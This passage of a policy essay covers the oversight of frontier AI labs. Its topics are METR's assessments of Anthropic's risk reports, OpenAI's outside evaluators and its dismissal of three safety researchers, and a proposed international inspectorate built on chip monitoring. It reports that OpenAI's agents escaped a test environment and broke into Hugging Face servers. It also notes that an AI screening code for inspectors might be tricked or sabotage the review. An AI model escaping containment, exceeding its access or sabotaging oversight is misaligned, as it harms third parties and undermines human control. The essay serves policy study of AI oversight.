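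Jurkovic and colleagues judged that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

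Anthropic has since given METR much better access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that the company could still require some redactions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), one of two reports released on 5 November, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

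The other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and listed in general terms what it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers would have needed to see it to check METR's judgement.

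The October review was based on little access and published without redactions, while the November assessment was based on much more access but heavily redacted. Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, and a government inspector would also have to keep commercial secrets. But the inspector could still act on unpublished evidence, for example by suspending an experiment. METR's only sanction is publication, so each redaction weakens it.

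Voluntary schemes also allow companies to leave. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents inside the companies might operate beyond their control. Participants could redact findings or withdraw without any announcement, and METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot for robust accountability. If a fifth company had joined and then left because of bad results, the public would still have seen only these four names.

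Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it lacks independence and staff, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges is clearly right about legal power, because a bank can't remove those supervisors.

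The criticism of METR's independence is less convincing. Gyges published it in September, before METR called one part of Anthropic's risk report far from adequate and disagreed with another part about a threshold. Close social ties did not prevent either finding. But nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop a project and Anthropic refused.

OpenAI has gone less far. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, the evaluator Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but argues that the arrangement falls short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White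 House Accord, which may well be correct, since the Accord's commitments differ from Altman's promise.

A law could strengthen this model fairly easily. It could require every licensed facility to admit a reviewer, forbid the company to remove a reviewer without the regulator's consent, and entitle the regulator to the full report even if the company redacts the public version.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

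Inspectors learn a lot from employees, who know which alarms people ignore and which tests they rushed. A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain employees' position is when the inspector is a private body that the company has invited in.

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed dismissing Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

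OpenAI said the dismissals were for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not describe the violations, but said its work required a high degree of trust.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had blamed his dismissal on how he communicated with METR but gave no details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that how OpenAI had communicated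 about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality policy while trying in good faith to help an evaluator, particularly if nobody has written down what the evaluator may hear. Outsiders can't judge the case without knowing what information the researchers shared. Other employees don't know either, so some will probably say less to evaluators, even if OpenAI was entirely in the right.

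Existing law only partly protects staff who report safety concerns to inspectors. US law protects nuclear workers from dismissal for reporting safety concerns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to public authorities or to responsible people inside the company. A private evaluator such as METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company, so this protection does not cover reports made to it. A licensing law could give accredited inspectors the same status as public ones and exempt what staff tell them from confidentiality agreements. The inspectors would then need strict duties of secrecy.

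### An international inspectorate

In *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023), leaders of OpenAI proposed an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict deployment. The post did not settle who would appoint the inspectors or what would happen to a country that refused them.

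*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) sets out a much more detailed plan. The aim is to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Other countries could join the council later, but keeping it small would make the agreement easier to change.

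The draft sorts the training of new models by the total number of calculations involved:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations**, training is banned.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**, developers need approval, and the coalition monitors the work.
- **Below 10²²**, no approval or monitoring is necessary.

Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the upper limit.

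Inspectors would enforce these limits mainly by monitoring chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. An unmonitored group could therefore break the approval rule quickly, but would need years or several hidden clusters to break the ban.

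Under Scher and colleagues' plan, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. The researchers hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later allow fewer inspections. The plan also includes challenge inspections of suspicious sites.

Better algorithms can make a model more capable without using more computation, so the draft also restricts research. It bans some research and allows other research, which it calls controlled, to continue under monitoring. The work of a licensed containment facility would have to count as controlled research, and a facility that wanted to train a model above 10²⁴ operations would need an exception to the ban. Negotiators would have to decide which dangerous experiments were worth an exception, much as the US government now decides which gain-of-function research it will fund.

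In Scher's later paper, the inspectors who enforce the research rules would work for a verification authority, perhaps a technical body staffed by representatives of the member countries. They could be stationed permanently inside organisations likely to break the rules, including today's leading AI developers, and could review plans for controlled research in advance. They could also interview researchers, with someone from the researcher's own country overseeing the interview. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve searches.

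An AI system could protect a company's secrets by screening its code and telling inspectors only whether it had found banned research. Scher notes that inspectors would have to know that the system had screened all the code, and that it had not been tricked and was not sabotaging the review. If licensed facilities study AI systems because people can't yet trust them, inspectors should be wary of relying on a similar system to check the facilities.

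Resident inspectors would also do little about secret projects. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had produced about half of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A project of that size could fit in an ordinary office. But researchers often need larger experiments to find out which ideas work at scale, and these experiments are easier to detect.

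The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a legal power to inspect can go unused. Any member can demand an inspection of any facility in another member country at short notice, and the host may not refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. A government may hesitate to make an accusation that could prove wrong or provoke a demand in return.

The nuclear comparison is also limited because copying model weights doesn't leave a shortage, as stealing nuclear material does. IAEA inspectors can look for such a shortage by measuring a country's material and comparing it with the declared stock. Chips are more like uranium because inspectors can count them, which is probably why Scher and colleagues built their plan around chips.

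The United States and China have agreed on much less than this. In September 2026 the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen and said afterwards that they agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

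None of these reported agreements gives either country a right to inspect the other's facilities. The incident channel might still be a useful start, because countries could use it to exchange reports of failed containment. A shared record of failures would help them agree on what an inspector should look for. As with smallpox, each government might eventually admit inspectors because it wanted the other to do the same.

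### Would inspectors depend on the companies they inspect?

Few people understand the most advanced AI systems well enough to inspect them, and most who do work for the companies that build the systems. A regulator would have to hire from these companies, and its staff might hope to return to them for higher pay. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI.

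An inspectorate for a few licensed facilities would not need many AI researchers. Ten facilities with ten resident inspectors each would require 100 people, or 1% of a field of 10,000. A general prohibition would also end many of the other jobs now open to these researchers. The regulator could bar inspectors from working for a licensed facility for some years after leaving, and move resident inspectors between sites before they became too close to the staff. Security engineers with no special knowledge of AI could check the locks, shielding, network connections and data limits.

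This reply is weaker for judgements about the model itself. If the facility's researchers say a strange result is harmless, an inspector may have no other experts to ask. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A regulator could ask an independent team to repeat the most important tests on the same model. This would be easier than in biology because a model can be copied exactly, but the second team would need an equally secure place to work.

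### Would accreditation make dangerous work look respectable?

A certificate can reassure people about more than its issuer examined. METR's October review could accurately be summarised as an independent evaluator agreeing with Anthropic that the risk was low. That summary would omit that METR thought Anthropic's report inadequate, and that METR agreed mainly because the models at that time were limited. Gyges goes further and argues that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

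Biosafety approvals are usually narrow, and registration to work with select agents does not mean that regulators consider the research worthwhile. An AI certificate could similarly name the model, tools, experiment and expiry date, and state what the inspectors did not test. A separate body could decide whether the experiment should happen. Regulators could also publish how many applications they refuse, since a certificate that every applicant receives provides little information.

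Careful wording will not stop a company from advertising its certificate. Defenders of accreditation can reply that dangerous work is worse without inspection, which is a sound argument if the work would happen anyway. The argument is much weaker under an enforceable prohibition, because the experiment would not happen without a license. The regulator would then have to show that the knowledge gained was worth the risk, which it could not do by certifying the building.

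### Could a standard spread the facilities it was meant to limit?

Once a few AI facilities had certificates, others might argue that they deserved the same permission because they met the same requirements. Each country might also want its own facility for prestige or defence. Standards were probably not the main cause of the growth in BSL-4 laboratories, but demand for AI facilities could be much greater than demand for those laboratories, because AI facilities would offer military and commercial advantages that few pathogen laboratories can match.

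The number of facilities matters because a single theft of weights can undo the precautions everywhere else. If each facility has a 1% chance per year of losing a dangerous model, independently of the others, then over ten years one facility has about a 10% chance of a loss, and five have about a 39% chance of at least one. Sharing a facility between countries would reduce the number of targets, but it would also give more people a reason to visit and more governments a claim on the results.

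The law would have to set the number of facilities. A government could issue a fixed number of licences and require each applicant to show why existing facilities could not do the work. An international agreement could set a total. Limits on large groups of chips outside monitored sites would make it harder to build an extra facility unnoticed. Regulators might also publish the tests facilities must pass while keeping the details of successful security designs confidential. Countries without a licence would object that the cap preserved the advantage of those that had one, as countries without nuclear weapons have long objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some might accept the cap if they had access to the results or a right to send researchers and inspectors to another country's facility.
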